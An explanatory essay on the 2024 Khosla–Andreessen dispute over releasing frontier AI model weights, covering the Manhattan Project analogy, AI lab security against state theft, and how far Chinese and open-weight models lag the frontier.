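# Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen's 2024 dispute over open-source frontier AI

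## What Khosla and Andreessen said in March 2024

In early March 2024 the venture capitalists Vinod Khosla and Marc Andreessen argued on the social network X over whether developers should openly release the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models. Khosla likened doing so to open-sourcing the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, during an economic war with China. Andreessen replied that AI is mathematics, not a weapon, and that companies of every size and open communities should be free to build it.

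Khosla co-founded the computer maker Sun Microsystems. *Vinod Khosla on OpenAI, national security and AI's climate impact* (Albergotti, 2024) credits him with pioneering the idea of open-source software there. His firm, Khosla Ventures, invested $50 million in OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in 2019. Andreessen co-wrote Mosaic, an early web browser, co-founded Netscape, and runs the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) with Ben Horowitz. His firm had also bought OpenAI shares, and *Marc Andreessen and Vinod Khosla are tussling over a future* (Garfinkle, 2024) points out that this put the two men on the same team.

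A model like the one behind ChatGPT consists mostly of its weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. Open source in the strict sense also requires the code and enough information about the training for outsiders to study and rebuild the system. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights, and everyone else uses the model through the developer's service or a licensed partner. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023 but not the training data, so it was an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-4 was closed.

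Khosla and Andreessen, like many others, both said "open source", usually to describe open-weight release. On a panel that a16z published the next month, Mitchell Baker of Mozilla wanted a separate label for the middle of the range, "a open something, not open source, but open". The dispute was about frontier models, the most capable of their time, which Khosla called "state of the art".

The quarrel began when Elon Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left in 2018, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 29 February 2024. According to Quartz, Musk alleged breach of contract, breach of fiduciary duty and unfair business practices, arguing that OpenAI's partnership with Microsoft betrayed its founding commitment to put the benefit of humanity above profit. He asked the court to make OpenAI open its research and technology to the public. Benzinga's *'Would You Open Source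 The Manhattan Project'* reported that he also wanted the court to stop Microsoft from using GPT-4 and later models. His demand for openness helps explain how an argument about a founding agreement became one about open source within a day or two.

### The exchange, 2 to 4 March

On Saturday 2 March Khosla defended OpenAI. Newcomer (2024), in *New Partners at Khosla Ventures + Vinod Khosla Scraps on X*, dates the start of the fight to a post in which Khosla detected "a bit of sour grapes" in Musk's suit and added that people who can't innovate litigate. But Andreessen was answering a different post, in which Khosla declared his full support for Altman and the company and called the litigation "a massive distraction from the goals of getting to AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine as capable as a person in all areas). Andreessen replied, "Vinod is lobbying to ban open source."

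Andreessen named no bill, official or meeting to support the charge, so it is unclear what lobbying he had in mind. Khosla had come out firmly against open models at a conference the previous November because of China, according to Newcomer's *Two Titans on the Future of AI*. But speaking at a conference is not lobbying, and Khosla could want to guard the frontier without wanting to ban open source. Andreessen's post, dated 2 March, documents the accusation but provides no evidence that it was true.

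Khosla neither admitted nor denied the lobbying. He replied the same day, "would you open source the manhattan project?" He said AI was "more serious for national security" than the bomb, and that the United States was in "a tech economic war with China" that it had to win. This was "exactly what patriotism is about, not slogans". He had more than military security in mind, and wrote in a later post that AI was also about winning "economically and politically globally", with the world's values and political system at stake. Khosla had long described a war with China, and still did two years later, when *OpenAI investor Vinod Khosla, a vocal Trump critic, agrees with the president* (Gordon, 2026) quoted him on it.

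On Sunday 3 March Andreessen took up the comparison at length. *Elon Musk, Marc Andreessen, and other tech billionaires bicker* (Confino, 2024) gives the longest record of what followed. Andreessen asked readers to assume, "for discussion", that AI in 2024 was like atomic technology in 1943 and that the danger was the Chinese Communist Party getting hold of it. On that assumption, he wrote that OpenAI had "the security equivalent of swiss cheese" compared with the vetting, surveillance and armed guards of the wartime project, and that the government must therefore nationalise it at once. He also posted a still from the 2023 film about Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who led the bomb laboratory, showing him naked on a sofa.

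Then he replied to himself: "Of course every part of this is absurd." Three numbered points followed.

1. "AI isn't nukes, it's math."
2. Anyone may work on AI, from the largest firms to start-ups, lone programmers and open-source groups.
3. Governments should not nationalise AI companies, "de jure or de facto".

Confino's copy of the post breaks off partway through the third point, after an opening bracket and the words "government-protected". The next word was probably "cartel". The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?* summarises a 2023 essay in which Andreessen argued that governments must not let big AI companies set up a protected cartel based on mistaken claims about AI risk. If the missing word was "cartel", he considered a licensed or sheltered group of laboratories a form of nationalisation, and his objection to Khosla was that guarding the frontier would create such a group.

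Andreessen was therefore not proposing that the government nationalise OpenAI. *Marc Andreessen says OpenAI is the ‘security equivalent of swiss cheese’* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that he clarified he did not want the government to step in, and that he called people like Khosla "AI authoritarians". It is less clear how much of the rest he took back. In the long post he also wrote that "my own assumption" was that China had already penetrated every American AI laboratory. This seems to be his own view rather than a premise borrowed from Khosla, but he presented it as an assumption and offered no evidence for it.

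Musk replied to Andreessen's post the same day, writing, "It would certainly be easy for a state actor to steal their IP." Musk, who was suing OpenAI at the time, supported the point about weak security but did not address whether frontier models should be open. In his other remark, he agreed with the investor Jason Calacanis, who had protested that Musk could hardly have failed to get in early at a company he founded. "Vinod doesn't know what he is talking about here," Musk wrote.

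Khosla accepted the complaint about security and proposed a policy to address it. The country's help with cyber defence, he wrote, "should be given and required" wherever a laboratory works on state-of-the-art AI. This would make protection a duty of the laboratories as well as a service to them. Andreessen attributed the fears about AI to habit, writing that every significant new technology meets "a ginned-up moral panic". This did not quite answer Khosla, who did not share the fear that AI itself might turn on people and in November had dismissed talk of existential risk as "nonsensical". Khosla feared an enemy state with better AI, and he concluded that development "should not be slowed" because he considered hostile states a danger "orders of magnitude bigger".

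By Monday 4 March the two had moved on to alignment, the question of which goals and values developers build into a model. Khosla wondered which groups would decide, and Andreessen suggested "crazed activist lunatics" at a few giant technology companies in Northern California and Washington State. Confino counts this as common ground, but the two agreed at most that the question was worth asking, since Khosla was defending one of the Northern Californian companies that Andreessen presumably had in mind.

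### Where they agreed and where they did not

Khosla set out his position more fully in a Bloomberg television interview about Musk's lawsuit. In CEOInterviews' *Vinod Khosla on AI export controls*, he wants the export of state-of-the-art AI controlled "as closely as we control nuclear technology". About a minute earlier in the same interview, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Vinod Khosla on AI competition with China*, he appears to recommend the opposite, saying that if the technology is powerful, "we should be open sourcing it and giving it to China", along with Russia and North Korea. The transcriber either dropped a "not" or turned a sarcastic question into a statement, and in both cases Khosla was arguing against open-sourcing it.

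Khosla said in the interview that he was "still a big fan of open source in almost all other areas", and he included AI that was not state of the art among them. He did not say where the state of the art begins. By his wording, the restriction would also stop applying to a model once better ones overtook it, so he could in principle have accepted the release of GPT-4's weights a few years later. Andreessen's charge that Khosla wanted to "ban open source" fits this position only if "open source" means open frontier models.

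Andreessen set no such boundary. He thought anyone should be free to build AI at any level of capability, and he did not think this would harm national security. At an a16z event in January, recorded in Cowen (2024), *Marc Andreessen and I talk AI at an a16z American Dynamism event*, he said that it is "really hard to do security without open source", and contrasted two schools of computer security, one of which hides the source code so that attackers cannot find its flaws. His point is reasonable for software that has to withstand attack, but it does not address Khosla's worry that China would use the model, because a model with no security flaws would be just as useful to China.

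Despite the insults, Khosla and Andreessen agreed on a good deal. Neither wanted to slow AI down or took existential risk seriously as a reason to restrict it. Both wanted America to stay ahead, and in his 2023 essay Andreessen had made global dominance for Western AI the ultimate goal. Khosla did not ask for nationalisation, and Andreessen rejected it outright. Their agreement on security was one-sided, because Khosla seriously endorsed a demand that Andreessen had raised as part of a thought experiment. They disagreed about whether the United States should keep the best models secret from rivals, and about who would gain at home if it did.

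### Research, code and weights

The posts use "open source" for at least three different acts. A laboratory can publish its research in a paper that describes how it built a model and how well the model performs. A rival who reads the paper still has to find the engineers, data and chips, and repeat the training. The laboratory can also release the code that trains or runs the model, which saves the rival some labour but hardly any of the computing bill. Or it can release the weights, which give the rival the finished model with no need to train it. The laboratory cannot recall the copies afterwards. A laboratory can do one of these without the others. In 2020, for example, OpenAI published a long paper on GPT-3 but did not release the weights.

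Khosla seems to have favored keeping more than model weights secret. Hetzner reports that he defended OpenAI's decision to publish less and less of its research. In an undated post quoted in IESE's *The Open-Source AI Debate Pits Tech Leaders Against Each Other*, Khosla granted that the fastest way to make progress is to "throw your work into the hand of the greatest number of people". That was how basic science works, he wrote, but "this is not basic science. This is the Manhattan Project." He therefore knew that secrecy would slow progress somewhat and thought it worthwhile, although he also held that the country must not slow down. He did not explain in the posts how these views fit together. Perhaps he thought a secret lead was worth more than faster progress shared with a rival.

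Andreessen was no more precise. He imagined China downloading "American AI research and code" every night, but didn't mention the weights, the one item a thief could use immediately. In 2023 he had also objected to bans on open-source AI on free-speech grounds, and there too he was talking about code. Fortune (2023) reported his complaint on a podcast that people would be told "they can't write code and put it on the internet". That objection is strong against a ban on publishing papers or programs, but less obviously so against a limit on releasing weights, which are numbers that nobody wrote in the ordinary sense.

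Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, distinguished these items more clearly than either investor. In a post about his testimony to the US Senate, which IESE also quotes, he credited the field's rapid progress to the free exchange of ideas, "scientific publications, open-source code, and trained models", and said that this openness kept the United States ahead. A government could restrict trained models without restricting publications or code. A proposal to "ban open source" could therefore mean anything from limiting the release of weights for a few very large models to prohibiting the publication of research, and the exchange on X doesn't show which of these Andreessen thought Khosla wanted.

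### Reactions

LeCun also joined the dispute, on Andreessen's side. "No one is asking for closed-source AI to be banned," he wrote, but some people were "heavily lobbying governments around the world" to ban or limit open-source AI. He divided them into those who invoke military and economic security and those who invoke "the fantasy of existential risk". Khosla clearly belongs to the first group. Like Andreessen, LeCun did not name the lobbyists, and he worked for the largest American company giving away model weights, so his post adds no evidence for the accusation. Confino connects the accusation to the worry about regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules that govern them to keep out rivals. He adds that neither camp wanted to ban open or closed research completely.

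J. D. Vance, then a Republican senator from Ohio and later vice-president, also replied. In posts on X on 3 March, he asked why ChatGPT had such a political bias if Khosla believed AI to be as dangerous as a nuclear weapon. He considered one of the biggest risks to be a partisan group using AI to spread left-wing bias through the information economy, and wrote that "the solution is open source". Supporters of open models shared the quotation when Donald Trump chose Vance as his running mate that summer. VentureBeat could not find it in the transcript of a Senate hearing on AI and mistakenly suggested that it might be a summary of his remarks there. At the hearing Vance had made the related point that rules written in haste under pressure from the leading companies would work "to the advantage of those incumbents".

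IESE, a business school, noted that Khosla did not take his analogy to its conclusion. The Manhattan Project was a government programme, whereas opponents of open models proposed licences and approvals above some level of capability. These would favour large incumbents and hurt start-ups and anyone who wanted to share models freely. Andreessen's third point was similar, but sarcastic.

In her newsletter of 5 March, Garfinkle described the argument as "intellectual, even religious", and suggested several reasons why two OpenAI shareholders might have it in public. They might be building their brands in an industry increasingly hungry for attention, they might believe what they said and want to convert others, or they might be as anxious as everyone else about a technology bigger than either of them. The Peak's *The billionaires are fighting about AI again* focused on financial interests, noting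 that Andreessen's firm had also invested in Mistral, an open-source competitor of OpenAI. More than one of these explanations could be true.

OpenAI responded to Musk's lawsuit, which had started the dispute, by releasing old emails in which Musk agreed that its technology should be closed. Later in March, Musk announced that his own company, xAI, would make its chatbot Grok open source.

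## The Manhattan Project comparison and the limits of secrecy

Khosla's question about the Manhattan Project leaves most of his argument unstated. Written out, with the conclusion last, it is roughly this:

1. The country with the best AI will gain decisive economic, military and political power.
2. Releasing a frontier model hands it to America's rivals, above all China.
3. Withholding the model keeps it from them, at least for long enough to matter.
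4. The United States should therefore withhold its frontier models.

Khosla made the comparison again in May 2024 at the Hill and Valley Forum, a meeting of technology investors and politicians in Washington, in a session with Senator Todd Young of Indiana. According to the notes for Upstream's recording of the session, *AI in the Techno-Economic War with China* (2024), the winner of the race would have "economic and military control" over Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America. Unlike an atomic bomb, which gives a country most of its benefit without being used, AI could bring this sort of influence only if people abroad used it. On Khosla's view, America should therefore sell its AI widely while keeping the models at home, which is possible when closed models are offered as a service.

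The second premise is hard to dispute for open weights, since anyone can download them. The third is more doubtful, and Khosla qualified it. In October 2024 he told Albergotti that state-of-the-art training was something to "hold close to the chest", but conceded that some models "can be reverse engineered". He noted that OpenAI did not let users ask its new reasoning model how it had reached a conclusion, because the answer might contain hints about the technology. A laboratory that keeps its weights secret can therefore still reveal something about its technology through the model's answers, which matters a good deal for China's progress.

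Two months later, Khosla went further in an interview with James Joaquin of the investment firm Obvious Ventures (Joaquin 2024, *If You Want Something, Try To Make It Happen*). He said he "was lobbying to ban open-sourcing state-of-the-art AI models" long before the subject became fashionable, and had spent two years talking to senators, the CIA and a national security adviser. Andreessen's accusation in March was therefore probably right about frontier models, though Khosla still supported open source elsewhere. Khosla also said he would prefer that the Chinese "published their research and we didn't". But he praised OpenAI for delaying its latest model by a month or two so that security officials could examine it, and thought this might let open-source AI coexist with national security. Such a review would keep a model from China only if officials could block its release, and he did not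 say whether they should have that power.

### Andreessen's reductio

In his long post of 3 March, Andreessen accepted the comparison and took it to a conclusion he expected nobody to accept. If AI was like the bomb, he argued, the laboratories needed the same protection as the bomb project. In the passages Confino quotes, this meant clearances for staff, continual monitoring at work, and fortified buildings under armed guard. Andreessen wrote that OpenAI had none of this. By his reasoning, a Chinese agent could bribe the cleaners to plug USB devices into laptops, so China must already be copying everything, and the government would have to nationalise OpenAI immediately.

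This is a reductio ad absurdum. Andreessen meant readers to reject nationalisation as absurd, and therefore to reject the comparison with the bomb that led to it. Some coverage did not make this clear at first. Hetzner, writing early on 4 March, opened by describing Andreessen as worried and quoted the line about nationalising OpenAI as Andreessen's own suggestion, explaining only further down that he did not want the government to intervene. Confino, writing that afternoon, called the post a thought exercise.

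The mistake was easy to make, because Andreessen probably meant what the post said about espionage, though it seems he did not mean what it said about nationalisation. On 30 January he had told the economist Tyler Cowen that software companies are "very easily penetrated", and that a thief could hire the janitors to put a USB stick into a machine at three in the morning. In the transcript, Conversations with Tyler's *Marc Andreessen on AI and Dynamism* (2024), he does not present the remark as part of a thought experiment.

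Andreessen's reductio fails because its absurd conclusion does not follow. A government can impose security on a company without owning it, as the United States does with private defence contractors. Even the Manhattan Project relied on companies, including DuPont, which built and ran the government-owned plutonium plant at Hanford in Washington State. Andreessen might have called such an arrangement de facto nationalisation, but he would then have needed to explain why Khosla's much milder proposal of compulsory protection with government help was also absurd.

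A few months later, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, accepted most of the steps in Andreessen's argument but drew the opposite conclusion, that the labs should be secured, which is the usual response to weak security. In *Lock Down the Labs*, part of his *Situational Awareness* (2024), he wrote that without secure weights "we're just building AGI for the CCP", and he compared the theft of weights to the Nazis obtaining an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos.

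Andreessen could argue from weak security to open release only by also assuming that China steals so much, so quickly, that secrecy keeps nothing from it. If so, closed models would deprive only American start-ups, universities and allies, and the argument for releasing them would be strong. But if theft is slow or uncertain, China is still worse off than with a free download, because its agents have to steal each new model separately and may fail or get caught. The laboratory can also improve its defences after a theft, but it cannot take back a model it has released.

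### What the atomic spies gave the Soviet Union

Andreessen used the Manhattan Project as his standard for security. But as Hetzner noted, Soviet spies had infiltrated Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who worked there with the British team, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945. David Greenglass, an army machinist, passed on sketches of the moulds for its explosive lenses. Both men had permission to be there, so the guards and fences didn't stop them. The first Soviet bomb, tested on 29 August 1949, was a close copy of the American design.

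Estimates of how much time spies saved the Soviet Union are speculative, but they fall within a fairly narrow range. In 1951 the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy estimated at least 18 months. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without the spies by 1951 or 1952, a difference of two or three years.

The spies could not supply uranium or plutonium, and producing them was most of the work. The Manhattan Project spent more than four-fifths of its money at Oak Ridge and Hanford, where it produced the material, and only about 4% at Los Alamos. The Soviet project was very short of uranium at first. Its scientific leader, Igor Kurchatov, reportedly thought that about 100 tonnes of uranium oxide found in defeated Germany had saved a year, nearly as much time as the committee estimated all the espionage had saved.

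The United States also published part of the secret. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the army released a report by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth on how the project worked. The Smyth Report described the methods of separating uranium and explained that reactors could make plutonium, but left out implosion, the technique that set off the plutonium bomb. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wanted a clear line between what scientists could and could not discuss, and he warned in the foreword that anyone who disclosed more faced penalties under the Espionage Act. A Soviet publisher soon published a Russian translation.

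The literal answer to Khosla's question is that the government did open part of the Manhattan Project, within a week of first using the bomb. It released something like a long research paper but kept the detailed designs secret and, above all, kept control of the fissile material. This precedent is awkward for Andreessen, who did not want a line between what is released and what is withheld, and for Khosla, who defended OpenAI when it published less of its research.

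Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to fissile material. Developers need huge numbers of them to train a frontier model, few companies can make them, and the United States restricts their sale to China. A country that steals a training method still needs the chips, just as Soviet bomb designers still needed plutonium. Stolen weights need no further training, which is why Aschenbrenner compared them to finished bombs rather than blueprints. The thief needs chips only to run the model, and a shortage would limit how many copies could work at once.

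Chips are also harder to control than plutonium, since ordinary businesses buy them and use them for years. Khosla was less concerned about guarding chips than about guarding technology still in development. He told Albergotti that a data centre in the Gulf was "probably fine" but that sending such technology there was not. Manhattan Project officials had worried about both fissile material and technical secrets, but the project's longest-lasting advantage came from the material.

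The Manhattan Project shows that strict security doesn't always keep secrets. It also shows that secrecy can still be useful after spies get in, since the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until four years after the United States. But it cannot establish how long an American lead in AI would last, because the four-year gap depended on access to uranium, the war's devastation of the Soviet Union and a few spies who happened to be in the right place. Khosla's third premise also requires a comparison with how soon the Soviet Union would have had a bomb if the Americans had published everything, which nobody knows.

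### How well the laboratories guard their models

*Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, ranks defences in five levels by the attackers each could probably stop. The industry still uses this scale. Level 1 stops amateurs, and level 3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the leading cyber powers, and level 5 most of their top-priority operations. If Khosla is right about what is at stake, Chinese intelligence would give American AI top priority, and the laboratories would need level 5.

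AI companies were nowhere near Manhattan Project-level security when Khosla and Andreessen argued. In 2023, a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system and taken information about its technology. Attack Surface AI's *Closing the AI Security Gap* cites the incident as an early warning. The public did not learn of it until July 2024, when *The New York Times* reported that the hacker had read staff discussions but had not reached the systems on which OpenAI built its models. On 6 March 2024, two days after the exchange on X ended, American prosecutors announced that they had charged a Google engineer with stealing more than 500 confidential files about the company's AI technology.

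Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a task force on level 5 security, mentioned the Google case in her talk *Security* (2025). She estimated that most frontier laboratories were finishing level 2 and moving towards level 3, with perhaps a few starting on level 4 and some much further behind. She made clear that this was her own impression, and the laboratories do not publish such ratings.

Little seems to have changed since. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews placed both OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, at or just below level 3. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official who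 has studied both companies, as saying that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". Attack Surface AI rates the leading companies slightly higher, placing them broadly at level 3 and crediting Anthropic with some level 4 measures.

Anthropic does not dispute the main point. Its description of its security standard, quoted by AI Lab Watch, excludes "state-sponsored programs that specifically target us". According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company again put the most capable state hackers and sophisticated insiders out of scope, and added that no frontier developer could stop them. A company has little reason to exaggerate its own weakness, so these statements are better evidence than the anonymous ratings.

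The same account describes an incident similar to Andreessen's story about the cleaners. In April 2026, contractors at outside data-labelling firms used a flaw in a data collection platform to get a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which the company had released only to selected partners. They had access to that model for about two weeks but did not get the weights.

Andreessen was therefore right that a determined state could probably steal from the laboratories. But he also assumed that China was already doing so, completely and every night, and none of these assessments reports that China has taken a frontier model's weights. According to The Washington Times (2024), a security official at one laboratory was unconcerned about Chinese theft because no Chinese model resembled the laboratory's work. Researchers at Gladstone AI, which had assessed AI risks for the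 State Department, found this baffling, since a spy has no reason to reveal what he has stolen. They were right, but the lack of visible evidence doesn't support Andreessen's assumption either.

Rosen told the *Financial Times* that better security could also slow the companies' work, because they would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, tighten control of their suppliers and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Thiergart thought that government clearances took too long for an industry with so many foreign engineers, that dividing staff into sealed compartments would reduce productivity too much, and that few of them would agree to move to the desert. The Manhattan Project did all these things in wartime. Khosla wanted protection without any loss of speed, which may not be possible. The industry is still working out what full protection would involve. The first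 version of a level 5 standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), came out only in May 2026.

Ideas are harder to guard than weights, which are large files that a company can make slow to copy. Thiergart pointed out that a valuable secret about training may be only a few lines of code, and a later RAND report lists 44 ways an attacker could obtain such insights. Someone could memorize such a secret and leave with it, as Fuchs could have done with much of what he knew. Secrecy may therefore protect a particular model better than it protects the methods behind it.

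### Does openness make AI more secure?

Andreessen's other argument is about software security. He told Cowen that hiding source code leaves its flaws in place, so anyone who steals the code gets "a complete index of all the problems". In his view, programmers should publish the code, let many people look for mistakes, and design it to be safe even when attackers can read it. Most security experts would agree, and cryptographers have held a similar view since the 19th century, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

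Kerckhoffs still required the key to be secret. A laboratory could follow his advice by publishing the code that protects its servers while keeping its weights private, and Khosla would have had little reason to object.

Repairs also work differently for weights than for code. When programmers fix a security flaw in open-source software, most users install the new version because the flaw puts them at risk. The developer of an open-weight model can release a safer version, but the old copies still work, and someone who wants help with a cyberattack will keep the old one. He can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, a point Thiergart made about stolen weights that applies equally to downloaded ones. The developer of a closed model can change it for every user at once, or switch it off, as long as nobody has taken a copy.

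Openness has security benefits. Outside researchers can study an open-weight model and find faults that its developer missed, and a hospital or bank can run one without sending private data to another company. Andreessen also told Cowen that every threat from AI has "a corresponding defense that has to get built", including AI that protects computers against AI-assisted attacks. Wide access would help more people build those defences, but it would also help attackers. Which side gains more probably depends on how quickly ordinary organisations can repair their systems once a new model makes flaws easier to find.

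## What China has gained from open and closed American models

Khosla and Andreessen were in effect disagreeing about a length of time. When an American laboratory releases a model's weights, China has the model the same day. Without the release, China might still get the capability later. Its agents could steal the weights, its companies could distil the model (train one of their own on its answers), or its researchers could work out the methods for themselves. The release saves China the time up to the earliest of these dates:

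time gained = earliest date of theft, distillation or own work − date of release

Suppose a laboratory releases a model in month 0. Without the release, Chinese agents could have stolen it in month 1, a Chinese company could have distilled it by month 5, and Chinese researchers could have matched it unaided by month 9. The release saves China one month if the theft would have succeeded and five months if it would have failed.

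Andreessen's argument assumes the first case, with theft so quick that the gain is close to zero. Khosla's assumes the second.

The same subtraction supports Khosla's exception for models that are no longer state of the art. If the laboratory waits until month 6 to release the model, the release saves China no time, because distillation has already supplied the capability. But the three routes produce different results. A thief gets the exact model, distillation usually yields an approximation, and a country that does its own work also learns how to build the next model. Distillation also depends on the laboratory letting customers use the model. A laboratory that kept a model entirely to itself and protected it from theft could make China wait until month 9.

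### Chinese military use of Llama

Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) describes the clearest case of direct use. Researchers at institutions linked to the People's Liberation Army (PLA) built a chatbot called ChatBIT from a version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion parameters, or weights. According to The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions*, they trained it further on 100,000 military dialogues, a tiny amount for the field, and did not specify exactly what the chatbot was for. Meta replied that its terms forbid military use, though it had little means of enforcing them against people who already had the weights. It also argued that one outdated version of Llama hardly mattered in the competition between the United States and China.

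ChatBIT's makers started from American weights, so its link to an American release is causal and not just a matter of timing. It is less clear how much time this saved them. Accounts differ on whether they used the original Llama, released in February 2023, or Llama 2, which followed in July. That September, Alibaba released Qwen-14B, a Chinese model of about the same size. If Qwen-14B would have served equally well, Llama gave the researchers a head start of two to seven months, and they no longer needed Llama by the time they published their paper in 2024. However, Alibaba's engineers acknowledged that they had adopted Llama's approach to training, so Qwen-14B might not have been released by September without Llama.

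If the researchers used the original Llama, the case is also partly a failure to keep model weights secret. Meta had given those weights only to approved researchers, but somebody posted them online within about a week. William Hannas of Georgetown University, quoted from the Reuters report in Pakistan Today's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, saw no way to keep China out of "the cookie jar". He thought the best Chinese and American scientists work together too much, and withholding weights would not change that.

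### From DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In 2023 the best open-weight models were American. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, counts the largest version of Llama 2 as the first open model to approach the frontier. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. R1 rivalled OpenAI's o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to *Open-weight models* by the research group Epoch AI.

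Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reports that it has 2.8 trillion parameters, making it among the largest open-weight models. Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, reported that K3 ranked second on the index run by Vals AI, a testing company. On the Intelligence Index run by Artificial Analysis, another tester, it ranked third, behind Claude Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol, and it cost less than either. Moonshot planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

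Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October and its weights on 4 November. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Artificial Analysis gave it 55 points, two more than Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, but three fewer than Claude Opus 5.5. Moonshot charged $2 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $10 per million of output. That was half the price of Opus 5.5 but the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, so Chinese models are not always cheaper.

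DeepSeek and Moonshot trained their own base models, so R1 and K3, unlike ChatBIT, were not built on American weights. Their release after Llama does not by itself show that Llama contributed to them. Published American research surely helped both companies, but they also contributed methods of their own. K3 uses a new way of connecting a model's layers that, in Moonshot's experiments, matched the standard design with 20% less training compute.

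American companies now build on Chinese weights. On 20 November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, which drew partly on documents and briefings from three companies. Airbnb told the committees that it ran customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from Moonshot. This became public only when an independent developer recognised the base model. DoorDash had made substantial use of 25 families of Chinese models. It expected that replacing one of them would take up to six months, but that it could drop most of the others almost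 at once.

The committees chose these companies as illustrations, so the examples cannot show how common the practice is. As a broader measure, the committees cited downloads from the leading site for sharing models, where Chinese models made up 41% of the total over the previous year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Many people download a model and never use it, while a company can download one once and serve millions of customers, so the figure is only a rough guide to use. Derivatives are slightly better evidence, since making one takes some work. Luong (2026) counted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen in *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China.

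The Chinese armed forces have made the same change. Military researchers adapted an American model in 2024, and two years later military buyers were asking for Chinese ones by name. A July 2026 tender for a PLA cyber training facility required DeepSeek, and a second project specified models from four Chinese companies for use on an isolated network. These tenders show which models the PLA wants, but they don't show how well the models work. The committees also found that people linked to a PLA cyber intelligence unit had repeatedly visited the Beijing headquarters of Zhipu, which makes the GLM models. According to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026), the latest visit was in August, and what the visitors discussed is unknown.

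An American open-weight model that is weaker than the best Chinese one saves China little or no time. Khosla's worry now applies mainly to the few American models that are better than any Chinese model, and their developers already keep those closed.

### How far open models lag

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days. For each major open-weight release, he counted back from the day the weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well. He used Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts old and new models on one scale, because the tests behind its better-known Intelligence Index change from version to version.

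By Raschka's measure, DeepSeek R1 was 130 days behind at its release, Kimi K3 was 95 and K3.1 Pro was 64. Moonshot appears to have released K3 on its planned date of 27 July, which was 95 days after OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. The measure grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so by 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it came out on 1 December, about three months behind Moonshot.

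Other methods mostly give longer estimates of the gap. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, and in May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had lagged by four months on average since January. The difference was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The scores are uncertain, however, and Epoch's range for Kimi K2.6, released in April, runs from 148 to 159, which includes both GPT-5 (150) and GPT-5.5 (158). CAISI, using its own tests in several fields, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about 8 months behind the frontier in April.

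Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares models on 17 benchmarks. Open models were roughly 4 to 6 months behind on the nine with public questions and 8 to 10 months behind on the eight with private questions. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, deliberately or not, so the private tests are probably the better guide to what a model can do on new problems. Both this comparison and CAISI's predate Kimi K3, and the gap may have narrowed since.

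The measurements suggest a figure between two and ten months, in place of the invented five. If American laboratories had released the weights of their best models on launch day, users of open models would have had those abilities about that much earlier. China's own gain might have been smaller, because Chinese companies also keep some models closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen3-Max. It might also have been larger, because, as Raschka points out, American laboratories may reach a score privately before they launch a model. Public tests would not reveal whether Chinese intelligence had stolen a model and used it quietly. The measurements show when open models caught up, but not whether their developers did so by distillation, by their own research or with the help of earlier American releases.

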